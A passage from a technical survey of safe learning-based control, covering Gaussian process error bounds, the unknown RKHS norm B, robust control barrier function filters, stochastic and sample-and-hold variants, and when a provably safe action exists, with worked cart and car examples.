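Here f is the unknown function, and σ_noise takes the place of R. B is a known upper limit on the *norm* of f, which measures how large and wiggly f is relative to the chosen kernel. If the dynamics have several components, each gets its own Gaussian process and a share of the allowed failure probability. For ten components and δ = 0.05, this raises the logarithm from 3.0 to 5.3.

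The remaining term, the information gain γ_N, is the most that N measurements could reveal about f:

γ_N = max ½ log det(I + K/λ),

where K is the table of kernel similarities between the N measured inputs, the maximum is over all choices of those inputs, and λ is now the noise variance that the regression assumes. Repeating a measurement reveals less each time. With λ = 1, the formula inside the maximum gives 2.3 for 100 measurements at one input and 34.7 for 100 measurements at inputs so far apart that the kernel treats them as unrelated. A flexible kernel, which treats most inputs as unrelated, therefore has a large γ_N and needs a wider bound.

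The proof splits the error into two parts. The first would remain even without noise, because finitely many measurements do not determine f between the measured points and the regression pulls its estimate towards zero. This part is at most B σ_N(x), which gives the first term of β_N. The second part comes from noise, and the proof bounds it with a betting argument.

Scale the noise so that R = 1, choose any function g, and consider

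M_N = exp(Σ (ε_s g(x_s) − ½ g(x_s)²)).

This is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on the noise with stakes given by g. Because the noise averages zero given the past and has light tails, the expected wealth is at most 1 for every g. Chowdhury and Gopalan average this wealth over functions g drawn at random from a Gaussian process. The average equals exp(½ εᵀ(I + K⁻¹)⁻¹ε) / √det(I + K), where ε is the list of noise values so far, and its expected value is still at most 1.

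With probability at least 1 − δ, a non-negative quantity of this kind stays below 1/δ for the whole run. Taking logarithms gives a limit on the noise in terms of ½ log det(I + K), which is at most γ_N. The resulting error bound is valid at all times because the limit holds throughout the run, and at all inputs because the same limit on the noise applies to every prediction.

The 2011 proof does not apply directly because its bound grows with the number of features. Researchers are still working on ways to avoid this growth. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) derives a dimension-free bound that depends on a running upper estimate of the noise variance.

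### Constants that change the answer

Chowdhury and Gopalan prove the formula for β_N only for a regulariser λ slightly above 1, but engineers usually set λ to the noise variance, which may be much smaller. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, by Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), gives a general form that replaces σ_noise in front of the square root with σ_noise/√λ, which equals 1 when λ is the noise variance. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), uses the bound in this form for learned dynamics.

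Capone and colleagues set λ to the noise variance but keep σ_noise in front of the root, which makes the noise term too small whenever σ_noise is below 1. For the cart after 100 readings, with B = 1 and δ = 0.05, their formula gives β_N of about 1.8, which is below even the 1.96 used in a textbook 95% interval at a single moment. The corrected value is about 5. The correction doesn't change how β_N grows with N, so it affects the amount of data their method needs more than the structure of their argument.

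Older constants err in the opposite direction. Castañeda and colleagues use a bound from 2010 that requires the noise to have a fixed maximum size:

β = √(2B² + 300 γ_{N+1} log³((N+1)/δ)).

For the cart after 100 readings, with sensor errors of at most 0.2, this comes to about 720. The half-width is then about 14, although the designer already knew the drift was at most 1.

Many implementations ignore the theory because it produces numbers like this. SafeOpt is a widely used method for tuning a system without trying unsafe settings. According to Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, its published implementations have all used rules of thumb, and many fix β at 2, 3 or 4. A fixed β cannot be right for an unlimited run, because γ_N keeps growing.

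A better remedy is to avoid the worst case in the definition of γ_N. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, observe that a controller needs the bound only after it has collected its data, so it can calculate log det(I + K/λ) for the inputs it measured. This value may be far below the maximum over all possible inputs. Their 2021 statement lacks the division by √λ, which the 2024 paper includes. They also prove a simpler bound without a determinant, but it requires the inputs to be independent of the noise, so it does not cover an agent that chooses its own data.

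### Whether more data tighten the bound

More data reduce σ_N(x) and increase β_N, so the half-width β_N σ_N(x) shrinks only if σ_N(x) falls by a larger factor than β_N rises. This happens for the cart's single unknown number. Between 1 and 10,000 readings, σ_N falls from 0.2 to 0.002, while β_N rises from 4.0 to 5.3.

For functions the answer depends on the kernel. Chowdhury and Gopalan report these upper limits on the growth of γ_N, where d is the number of inputs:

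| Kernel | Functions it describes | Growth of γ_N |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Straight lines and planes | d log N |
| Squared exponential | Infinitely smooth curves | (log N)^(d+1) |
| Matérn, with smoothness ν | Rougher curves, smoother as ν increases | N^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) log N |

The average standard deviation at the inputs the agent chooses is at most a constant times √(γ_N/N). Since β_N grows like √γ_N, the average half-width at those inputs is at most of order γ_N/√N. The bound is therefore guaranteed to tighten only if γ_N grows more slowly than √N.

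The squared exponential kernel meets this condition in any number of dimensions, but possibly only after an enormous amount of data. If every hidden constant were 1, γ_N/√N would fall below 1 after about 5,500 measurements with one input, but only after about 200 billion with three, such as the car's gap, speed and acceleration. For the Matérn kernel, the condition is d(d+1) < 2ν, which a common choice, ν = 5/2, meets only when d = 1. These rates date from 2009 and are upper limits, so the bound may still tighten when the condition isn't met, and sharper rates would relax the condition. But the current rates give a designer no assurance for a machine with many state variables. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe also point out that asymptotic rates are little use to a controller that needs an actual number.

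These averages also apply only where the agent measures. Elsewhere, the bound tightens only to the extent that the kernel correlates an input with the measured ones. Suppose the cart's drift varies along the track, and the designer uses a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.2, the distance over which the drift may change noticeably. If the cart measures only at x = 0, the standard deviation at x = 0.2 cannot fall below about 80 per cent of its initial value, however many measurements the cart takes. At the wall, five length scales away, the standard deviation barely changes.

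The half-width at the wall grows with more measurements at x = 0, because β_N rises and σ_N does not fall. If B is 1, it goes from 4.7 after 100 measurements to 5.3 after 10,000. Prajapat and colleagues prevent this by keeping only the models that satisfy every bound so far, so the set of possible models never expands. This is valid because all the bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ, and it would not be valid with separate 95 per cent intervals.

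Intersecting old and new bounds keeps them from getting looser but adds no information about the drift near the wall. To tighten the bounds there, the cart must take measurements closer to the wall, or the designer must choose a longer length scale, which assumes that the drift changes more gradually.

### One fixed function or a random one

The probability 1 − δ in these bounds is over the noise only. The function f is fixed, like the physics of a particular machine, and the bound holds for every f whose norm is at most B. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) notes that even an adversary could choose f within that limit.

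Gaussian processes also support a different guarantee, in which f is random. The designer specifies a prior, a probability distribution over possible dynamics, and the confidence level is an average over functions drawn from it. Dhiman and colleagues work in this setting and leave the fixed-function version to future research. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) also treat f as random. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues describe their method as combining a grid over the inputs with a limit on the slope of f that holds with high probability.

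Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 drones whose dynamics vary as the prior describes. A 95 per cent guarantee over random functions would allow a bound that always fails on 50 of them and never on the rest, whereas a guarantee for a fixed function requires the bound to hold with 95 per cent probability on each drone. The first guarantee may satisfy the manufacturer, but it offers little assurance to people near one of those 50 drones.

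Neither guarantee implies the other. With a squared exponential or Matérn kernel, a function drawn from the prior has infinite norm with probability 1, so the fixed-function theorem does not apply to it. The fixed-function guarantee is more appropriate for exploration with a single machine, but the designer has to supply B, the bound on the function's norm.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues tested the common choice of β = 2 on fixed functions. They generated 100 functions of norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points from each. On average, a function left the supposed bound somewhere in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate depended heavily on the function, and an engineer with one machine would not know whether it was among the bad cases.

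### Nobody can measure B

The kernel k defines a bump k(·, x) centred on each input x. The functions it describes are weighted sums of these bumps, f = Σ α_i k(·, x_i), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a weighted sum is Σ α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j), summed over all pairs i and j. If k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height 10 has norm 10.

For a squared exponential kernel with length scale ℓ, the slope of f is at most B/ℓ. But B can't be worked out from the greatest slope, because a function with one sharp corner can have gentle slopes everywhere and still have an infinite norm under this kernel. An engineer can often say how quickly drag changes with speed, but that isn't enough to determine the B used in the theorem.

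Fiedler, Menn and colleagues reviewed the known ways to express the norm, including as an energy that penalises rapid oscillation. They found no way to derive a numerical upper limit B on the norm from realistic engineering knowledge, except in trivial cases. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and infers that methods whose safety depends on B cannot currently be guaranteed safe in practice.

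Fiedler, Menn and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, built in the same way as the earlier ones, to see how much this matters. They set δ = 0.01 wherever they used the theoretical bound.

| Rule for β | Runs that tried an unsafe input |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Theoretical bound with the true norm | 0 |
| Theoretical bound with the norm understated as 2.5 | 1,338 |

With the right norm, the formula failed fewer times than the 100 that δ = 0.01 would have permitted. It failed in 13 per cent of runs when the norm was wrong. The test used a single simulated function with no dynamics, so these percentages don't predict how often a robot would crash. But they show that a rigorous formula can fail far more often than δ allows when one of its inputs is wrong, and δ does not include the chance of a wrong input.

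One response to an unknown norm is to overestimate it. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, regard prior knowledge of the norm as a reasonable minimum requirement, and suggest choosing a deliberately high value when that knowledge is missing. Exploration then remains safe but may be slower. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues object that a very high value can stop exploration completely. They add that nobody can say what counts as a high value, because nobody has an intuition for the norm.

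In the cart example, the number of readings needed rises quickly with B. To guarantee that full reverse will hold the cart at the wall, the controller must establish that the drift is at most 1. With an accurate estimate of 0.5, this takes three readings if B = 1 and about 1,700 if B = 100. A cart far from the wall can take those readings safely, but there may not be time for them when a machine's braking ability must be established immediately.

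Another response is to estimate B from data, as *PACSBO* (2024) does. It also treats the norm as local, so the algorithm can explore more freely where the function is smooth. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, add statistical guarantees for the estimate. They report better performance and safety than earlier methods on simulators and on a real inverted pendulum.

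This helps because the designer no longer has to guess a number. But an estimate from data requires an assumption about how f behaves between measurements. Finitely many measurements can't rule out a narrow spike between them, and such a spike could have an arbitrarily large norm. The agent also has to collect its first data safely before it has an estimate.

### When the kernel is wrong

B can be finite only if the kernel can represent f exactly. Capone and colleagues mention that designers who know little about a system often choose a universal kernel, one whose functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Approximation is not enough for the theorem, because a continuous function can lie outside the kernel's space and still be the limit of functions in it. The norms of those functions then grow without limit.

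Even the right type of kernel may have the wrong settings. A squared exponential kernel with too long a length scale can exclude the true function from the space. Engineers often fit the length scale to the same data used in the bound, and the theorem does not allow for this. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe prove that certain moderate errors in the kernel degrade the bound only gradually. Other researchers have designed optimisation algorithms that tolerate an unknown kernel, but Fiedler, Menn and colleagues warn that these may sample unsafe inputs while they adapt.

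Conformal prediction could remove the need for B and the kernel's assumptions. It sets the width of an interval from the size of past prediction errors. Its standard form assumes that past and future errors are exchangeable, which is not true when an agent moves into new regions because of what it has learned. Its coverage guarantee also holds on average over predictions, not for all of them at once.

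Fiedler, Menn and colleagues prefer to base safety on quantities that engineers already understand. Their method, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, needs a limit L on how steeply f can change and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. After a reading y at one input, it accepts another input as safe if

y − E − L × (distance between the two inputs) ≥ the safety threshold.

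The bound follows because the true value at the measured input is at least y − E, and the function can fall by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The bound holds with certainty if L and E are correct, whatever the kernel. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe input to try next, but a poor choice of β there can only waste measurements.

This robustness has drawbacks. LoSBO judges each new input from a single reading and subtracts the full error limit E, so it does not average the noise away as a Gaussian process does. It explored well in the reported experiments, but there is no proof that it will always explore adequately, and it probably would not on some unusual functions. An engineer also has to know L before the first experiment, because measuring the steepest slope could require trying inputs that the method is supposed to avoid.

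## From a model error bound to a safety guarantee

A uniform bound limits the error in the predicted rate of change of the state, whereas the barrier condition concerns the rate of change of h. One inequality connects them. Let ∇h be the gradient of h, the list of its slopes in each state variable, so that dh/dt = ∇h · dx/dt. Let μ_N(x, u) be the model's prediction of dx/dt after N measurements, and let σ_N(x, u) be the square root of the sum of its components' variances. If each component is wrong by at most β_N times its own standard deviation, the error in the whole prediction is a vector no longer than β_N σ_N. Its effect on dh/dt cannot exceed its length times the length of ∇h, which is at most some constant L_h. The true dh/dt is therefore at least

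∇h · μ_N(x, u) − L_h β_N σ_N(x, u).

This is the lower confidence bound on dh/dt. The robust filter requires it to meet the barrier condition,

∇h · μ_N(x, u) − L_h β_N σ_N(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Capone and colleagues use this filter with a small reserve added to the right-hand side.

The constant L_h makes the filter somewhat pessimistic, because it is the steepest slope of h anywhere, regardless of which components are uncertain. For the car with the barrier h = z − 1.8v, L_h is about 2.06. The gap to a stationary obstacle closes at exactly the car's speed, so only the acceleration is uncertain, and an error in the acceleration changes dh/dt by 1.8 times that error.

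### Why the filter is a cone programme

When the dynamics have the form f(x) + g(x)u, a suitable kernel makes the prediction linear in u. The variance is quadratic in u, because an error in g has a larger effect when the action is stronger, so σ_N is the length of a vector that depends linearly on u. The filter therefore requires the length of a vector to be no greater than a linear function of the action. This is a second-order cone constraint, and finding the nearest action that satisfies it is a second-order cone programme.

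Such problems are convex. If two actions pass the filter, every action on the line between them passes too, so a solver cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. Dhiman and colleagues derive the same kind of problem for their random-function guarantee. They note that the number of iterations grows with the logarithm of the precision required, so each extra digit takes about the same number of additional iterations.

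The cone affects the cart's commands when the strength of its motor is uncertain as well as its drift. Suppose its velocity is d + gu, the estimates are d = 0.6 and g = 1, and the half-width is 0.2√(1 + u²). If only the drift were uncertain, with a half-width of 0.2, a command of −0.8 would be enough at the wall. With both uncertain, the filter requires about −0.86, because reversing harder also makes the velocity less certain.

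### The proof

Suppose the system starts in the safe set. The proof that it stays there has four steps.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the uniform bound holds throughout the run. Assume that it does. Nothing in the remaining steps involves chance.
2. At every moment at least one action passes the filter, so the lower confidence bound on dh/dt for the applied action is at least −α(h).
3. The true dh/dt is at least its lower confidence bound, so the true system meets the barrier condition.
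4. The controller is *locally Lipschitz*, meaning that near any state the action changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state. The system then has only one possible trajectory, and the same comparison argument as for known dynamics shows that h never becomes negative along it.

Step 1 uses the uniform bound. A bound that held only at each point separately would fail here, even if the system made very few decisions, because the filter selects actions by their predicted safety. Suppose twenty candidate actions all fall just short of the barrier condition, and the model has an independent 95 per cent interval for each. Each action has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by mistake, but the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent, and the filter may then apply that action.

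Step 4 needs a controller that does not change abruptly with the state, which the filter does not automatically provide. Where the permitted actions shrink to a single one, the nearest permitted action can change abruptly. Capone and colleagues therefore require strict feasibility, meaning that at least one action must satisfy the condition with some margin. A result of Castañeda and colleagues then implies that the filtered controller is locally Lipschitz.

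New data can still make the action jump, because the model changes at each update. The safety guarantee holds as long as there are finitely many updates in any finite time. The state does not jump, so h starts each period between updates at the value it had at the end of the previous one, and the proof applies to each period in turn.

The margin ε makes step 2 possible, although it does not appear in any of the four steps. Capone and colleagues also use half of it as a reserve, by requiring the lower confidence bound to be at least −α(h) + ε/2. With α(h) = h, if h starts above ε/2, it stays above ε/2 while the filter is working. This leaves some distance in which to gather data if the filter runs out of permitted actions.

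### What uncertainty costs the cart

Return to the cart with a motor of known strength. Its true drift is 0.5, its estimate is 0.6 and the half-width is 0.2, so the drift could be as high as 0.8. With α(h) = h, the robust filter is

u ≤ h − 0.8.

If the learning algorithm always commands full speed, the cart moves at the limit. Its velocity is 0.5 + (h − 0.8) = h − 0.3, which falls to zero 0.3 short of the wall. A cart placed closer than that would back away. The cart is safe, but it cannot use the last 30 per cent of the track until the estimate improves.

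Suppose the estimate is 0.2 and the half-width is 0.1. The bound then puts the drift between 0.1 and 0.3, which is false because the true drift is 0.5. The filter becomes u ≤ h − 0.3, and the velocity at the limit is h + 0.2. Starting from x = 0, the cart reaches the wall after about 1.8 time units, still moving at 0.2. If the wall didn't physically stop the cart, it would settle 0.2 beyond it.

| Estimate | Half-width | Highest drift allowed for | Bound contains 0.5? | Resting place |
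|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.3 short of the wall |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.05 short |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | No | 0.5 short |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | No | 0.2 beyond |

When the bound is true, uncertainty makes the cart stop farther from the wall than necessary, by at most twice the half-width. A false bound can lead to a collision, but only if the cart underestimates its drift towards the wall. The cart with an estimate of 0.9 also has a false bound, but it overestimates the drift, so it only stops too early.

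A steeper α reduces these distances. With α(h) = 10h, the cart with the true bound stops 0.03 short of the wall, and the cart with the dangerous false bound settles 0.02 beyond it. The second cart still reaches the wall at velocity 0.2, because α(0) = 0 whatever the slope, so a steeper α does not soften the impact if the wall is solid.

### Working in steps

Computers control machines in steps, and many papers state the barrier condition that way:

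h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) h(x_t), with 0 < η ≤ 1.

In each step, h may lose at most a fraction η of its value, so after t steps it is at least (1 − η)^t h(x_0), which is nonnegative if h(x_0) is. This proof needs no derivatives and no assumption that trajectories are unique. However, h(x_{t+1}) can be nonlinear in the action even when the dynamics are linear in the action, so the filter may have to solve a non-convex problem.

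*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) avoids the difficulty by using only barriers that are linear in the state. It also assumes that the unknown part of the dynamics depends on the state and not on the action. The uncertainty at a given state is then the same for every action, so the constraint is linear in the action instead of a cone constraint.

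Their filter always returns an action. When none meets the condition, it chooses one with the smallest shortfall. Suppose the shortfall never exceeds r, so that h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) h(x_t) − r. Adding r/η to both sides gives

h(x_{t+1}) + r/η ≥ (1 − η)(h(x_t) + r/η).

This is the original condition for the function h + r/η, so the larger set h ≥ −r/η is forward invariant. With η = 0.1 and a shortfall of r = 0.01, h may fall to −0.1, past the intended boundary at h = 0. The limit on the shortfall must hold throughout the larger set, including the part outside the original set.

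The algebra is sound, but the stated probability does not follow from it. Cheng and colleagues use a two-standard-deviation interval, which gives 95 per cent confidence only at a single state, yet they claim the same confidence that the system stays in the set at all later times. Replacing the factor of 2 with a valid β_N would fix the result but make the filter more restrictive.

The experiments still went well. In one, the nominal model of a simulated pendulum overstated its mass and length by 40 per cent. Without the filter, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms repeatedly swung the pendulum far outside its permitted range of one radian either side of upright. With the filter, the pendulum stayed within the range throughout training under both algorithms. The filter held it at the edge of the range under the first policies, but no longer had to intervene by the end of training.

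The other experiment simulated five cars in a line, with the learning algorithm driving the fourth. Almost every unfiltered trial ended in a collision, even late in training, while the filtered trials kept the required two-metre gap throughout. These results show that a two-standard-deviation filter can work well on simple simulated systems, but they do not verify the 95 per cent figure. The theorem also does not cover the random accelerations in the car simulation, because it assumes deterministic motion.

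### Noise in the motion

If random disturbances such as gusts follow a normal distribution, one large enough to push the system out of a bounded safe set can occur at any step. The chance at each step may be tiny, but over an endless run such a disturbance will eventually come, so any filter's safety guarantee can cover only a finite number of steps.

Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2022), in *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions*, give one for H steps. Let s be the largest standard deviation of the noise in any state variable, n the number of variables and p the permitted probability of failure. Their condition on the predicted next state, before noise, is

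h(predicted next state) − L_h s √(2n log(Hn/p)) ≥ (1 − η) h(x_t).

The subtracted term comes from a union bound. With probability at least 1 − p, none of the Hn disturbances exceeds s√(2 log(Hn/p)), and n disturbances within that limit together move the state by at most √n times the limit.

This allowance can be much larger than necessary. Suppose the cart knows its drift exactly and acts every 0.1 time units with η = 0.1, while gusts displace it with a standard deviation of 0.01 at each step. For a 5 per cent chance of failure over 1,000 steps, the allowance is about 0.045 a step. The cart then settles at an average distance of 0.445 from the wall and varies around that point with a standard deviation of only 0.023, so the filter keeps it about nineteen standard deviations from the wall. The margin is this large because the filter allows at every step for the worst gust in the whole run,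 although an unbroken series of such gusts is practically impossible.

Unlike the robust filter, Luo and colleagues' filter draws one plausible model at random at the start of each episode and treats it as correct, because trying plausible models encourages exploration. If every plausible model predicts the next state to within e, for all states and actions, the error acts like a shortfall of L_h e, so h stays above −L_h e/η over the horizon. For the cart, a drift error of 0.2 shifts each step by 0.02, so the guarantee would allow the cart to end up 0.2 beyond the wall, the same distance as in the earlier case of the dangerous false bound.

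The limit e is uniform, as the proof requires, but it is an assumption about data collected before the algorithm starts. The paper shows how to obtain such data by sampling from a distribution that covers the whole space of states and actions. This procedure does not confine the samples to safe states, so it suits a simulator better than a real machine. The stated probability accounts only for the noise. A designer has to add the chance that the initial model bound is wrong and, for a run of 50 episodes, either accept up to 50 times the noise risk or divide p by 50.

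In one simulation, a wheeled robot crossed an unknown wind field. After ten episodes, its route scored 118.6 (lower is better), compared with 117.6 for a planner given the true wind field and 152.0 for a version that always used its best estimate. These runs had no obstacles, so they are evidence about learning speed, not safety. A pendulum experiment tested safety more directly, using a nominal model whose mass and length were 80 per cent too high. A filter using that model without learning let the pendulum exceed its angle limits, while the learning version kept it within them as training progressed.

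A less cautious approach limits the accumulated effect of the noise over several steps. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the *expected* value of h at the next step be at least (1 − η) h(x_t). They then bound the *exit probability*, the chance that h falls below zero at some point in the next K steps. They start from a 2024 theorem by Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, which requires that h never fall more than an amount c below its expected value in one step, and that its standard deviation be at most s. The exit probability is then at most

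(ξ²/(λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²) e^λ, with λ = (1 − η)^K h(x_0)/c and ξ = s√K/c.

Such bounds weaken quickly because of the factor (1 − η)^K. If the cart starts 0.5 from the wall, with the same gusts, and moves toward it as fast as the expected-value condition allows, its average distance after ten steps is 0.17, about eight standard deviations of the accumulated noise. After thirty steps the average is 0.02, less than one standard deviation. By then an exit really is likely, because the condition lets the cart's average position approach the wall while the gusts continue.

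The theorem has another weakness when the noise is normal, because no finite c limits every fall. Kaypak and colleagues use a neural network barrier whose output lies between −1 and 1, so no fall can exceed c = 2, but this limit is so loose that the result is almost useless. Their improvement allows a smaller c and adds a term equal to K times the probability that a single fall exceeds c. For normal noise this term is K exp(−c²/(2s²)). With K = 25, setting c to about 4.5 standard deviations makes this term 0.001.

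In one simulated run of a car-like robot driving in a circle between walls, the older bound stayed close to one. The new bound was close to zero over a horizon of 25 steps, but over 40 and 50 steps it rose whenever the robot approached a wall. At 0.02 seconds a step, 25 steps is half a second, while the whole run lasted 20 seconds. The calculation also used the true noise distribution, which a learning system would not have.

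Errors in the learned model require further slack. Kaypak and colleagues prove that the expected-value condition holds on the true system if their filter's condition is met with at least L_h(e₁ + e₂) of slack, where e₁ bounds the error in the predicted mean and e₂ bounds how far the model understates the spread of the noise. Training encourages this slack but doesn't guarantee it. In 1,000 test episodes on each of six tasks, robots with their method never violated a safety constraint, while every comparison method did on at least one task. The closest competitor, a planner with a large penalty for predicted collisions, had no violations on five of the six. These results are for policies tested after training, so they provide little evidence about safety during exploration.

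### Between updates

The continuous-time proof assumes that the filter recalculates the action at every instant. A real controller measures the state, chooses an action and holds it until the next update. The discrete-time condition alone does not solve this problem, because it constrains h only at the time steps, and a fast machine could clip the corner of an obstacle between steps.

Capone and colleagues assume a known limit V on how fast the state can change, so h can fall by at most L_h V Δt during an interval of length Δt. For a car travelling at up to 10 m/s with accelerations of up to 8 m/s², V is about 12.8 and h can fall by at most 26.4 metres per second. Between updates, h can therefore fall by up to 2.6 metres at ten updates a second, or 0.26 metres at a hundred. A buffer of this size keeps the system from leaving the safe set before the next update. Lasting protection requires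 the held action to keep satisfying the barrier condition until the controller replaces it.

A steep α makes this harder. Suppose the cart's drift is known, α(h) = 10h, and the control updates every 0.15 time units. At a distance of 0.1 from the wall, the filter permits a velocity of 1, which would carry the cart 0.15 before the next update, so it hits the wall. With α(h) = h, the filter would limit the velocity to 0.1, and the cart would still be 0.085 from the wall at the next update. In general, if α(h) = κh, κΔt must be at most 1 to keep the cart from crossing the wall between updates.

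Dhiman and colleagues calculate how long a controller may safely hold an action. At each update they require the action to beat the barrier condition by an amount ζ. They then limit how far the state can move while the action is held, and how much the barrier condition can change as a result. If L_f limits how sharply the dynamics vary with the state, L_α is the steepest slope of α, and |dx/dt| is the speed of the state at the update, the action remains safe for at least

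(1/L_f) log(1 + L_f ζ / ((L_f + L_α) L_h |dx/dt|)).

The derivation ignores any change in the gradient of h during the interval. The formula is therefore complete for barriers that are linear in the state, such as the cart's distance to the wall or its z − 1.8v, but a curved barrier needs an extra term. In their Gaussian process setting, L_f is an estimate that holds with a chosen probability, so the guarantee for each interval is slightly weaker than the guarantee at the update.

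The same reasoning covers errors in measuring the state. If the measured state may be off by a distance ρ, the barrier condition may be worse than calculated by up to (L_f + L_α) L_h ρ, so the filter needs that much extra slack. Dhiman and colleagues do not need this term because they assume exact measurements of the state, with noise only in its rate of change.

For the car, L_f = 1. With α(h) = h and ζ = 1, the formula gives an update interval of 0.019 seconds, or about 53 updates a second. The slack ζ must come from the margin ε, which is 4.4 for this barrier at speeds up to 10 m/s. If the controller updated only 12.5 times a second, ζ would have to be about 4.4. Holding the action between updates would then use up the entire margin, and even full braking could fail the filter if the model were slightly uncertain.

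## When a provably safe action exists

The safety proof assumes that some action passes the filter at every moment. If none does, the filter has nothing to output and the guarantee no longer applies. A control barrier function rules this out when the dynamics are known, but the robust filter also subtracts the model's uncertainty, which may leave no permitted action. In *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021) point out that a cone constraint can have no solution even on its own. They therefore ask how accurate the controller's model must be for the filter to find an action.

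### Half the margin

The margin ε gives a simple condition for when a provably safe action exists. Let w be the half-width of the confidence bound in units of dh/dt. In the robust filter, w = L_h β_N σ_N. Assume the bound holds, and consider the action that is best on the true system at any given state.

1. The true dh/dt under this action is at least −α(h) + ε, by the definition of the margin.
2. The predicted dh/dt is at least −α(h) + ε − w, because the model is wrong by at most w.
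3. The lower confidence bound is at least −α(h) + ε − 2w, because the filter subtracts w from the prediction.

The action passes if the last quantity is at least −α(h), so a half-width of at most ε/2 ensures that the filter has a solution. The half-width counts twice because the model may underestimate the action's effect on h by w, and the filter then subtracts another w in case the model has overestimated it. The bound needs to be this narrow only at the best action. The controller doesn't have to identify that action in advance, since the filter will find it or another that passes.

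Capone and colleagues need a narrower bound because their filter keeps half the margin, ε/2, in reserve. The best action is certain to pass only if ε − 2w ≥ ε/2, so w must be at most ε/4.

For the car with the barrier z − 1.8v and a top speed of 10 m/s, the margin is 4.4, so w can be at most 2.2. Acceleration is multiplied by 1.8 in dh/dt, so the controller's estimate of the effect of full braking must be accurate to within about 1.2 m/s², or 0.6 m/s² with the reserve. The stopping-distance barrier has no margin. On its boundary, the filter rejects full braking if the lower confidence bound is even slightly below zero, so no amount of data is enough there.

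The filter may still have a solution when the half-width exceeds ε/2. The estimate may happen to be accurate, or the system may be far enough from the boundary for α(h) to make up the difference.

### Counting the cart's measurements

The cart's margin is 0.5, so its threshold is 0.25. Give it a poorer sensor than before, with sub-Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1. After a fixed number n of readings, their average is within

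√(2 log(2/δ) / n)

of the true drift with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, this half-width first falls to 0.25 at 119 readings. (If the designer knew that the errors were exactly normal, the textbook interval would need only 62.)

That count covers a single estimate. For a controller that updates its filter after every reading, one way to make all the intervals hold together is to allow the nth a failure probability of 6δ/(π²n²). These allowances add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The half-width becomes

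√(2 log(π²n²/(3δ)) / n),

which takes 537 readings to reach 0.25. By then the allowance for a single interval is about one in ten million. Splitting the probability is enough here because the cart measures the same quantity every time, so its first n readings form an ordinary fixed sample for each n.

| Filter | Half-width needed | Readings, one fixed moment | Readings, valid at all times |
|---|---|---|---|
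| No reserve | 0.25 | 119 | 537 |
| Half the margin in reserve | 0.125 | 473 | 2,544 |

The counts depend heavily on the sensor. With the earlier sensor, whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, the counts in the first row would be 5 and 12.

Until the cart has taken enough readings, the filter may have no solution near the wall. Suppose the drift estimate is 0.6 with a half-width of 0.6, so the drift could be as high as 1.2. The filter then requires u ≤ h − 1.2. Since the strongest reverse command is −1, a solution exists only when the cart is at least 0.2 from the wall. Closer than that, the filter rejects every command, including full reverse, which would actually move the cart away from the wall at 0.5.

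The cart would not enter this strip under the filter's control. With the true drift of 0.5, it would stop 0.7 from the wall. A cart is in danger if it starts in the strip or a gust pushes it there.

### A brake whose effect is known

A person watching the cart in that strip would put it into full reverse, which is safe even before the cart takes any of the 537 readings. The drift adds the same amount to the velocity whatever the command, so full reverse is the best action for every possible drift. Under the margin assumption, the best action keeps the cart safe.

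The same argument works whenever dh/dt has the form a(x) + b(x)·u and the designer knows b, which lists how much each component of the action changes dh/dt. The best action depends only on b, so the controller can find it without knowing a. If the only action is a single brake, the designer needs to know only the sign of b. As long as braking slows the car, the hardest braking is the best action for the barrier z − 1.8v, even if the designer is unsure of the car's mass and the strength of its brakes.

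A designer who knows the size of the margin can also build it into the filter. If the cart's margin is at least 0.2, then the drift is at most 0.8, so the earlier filter u ≤ h − 0.8 is valid from the start and always has a solution. As readings show that the drift is nearer 0.5, the filter can let the cart come closer. Learning only loosens the filter here. Safety depends on the assumed margin, and data could not make up for a false assumption.

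Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, observe that many methods based on Gaussian processes assume that actions do not affect the uncertainty. If such a method also assumes a valid barrier with a positive margin, its designer could have kept the system safe without learning anything, and the data serve to improve performance.

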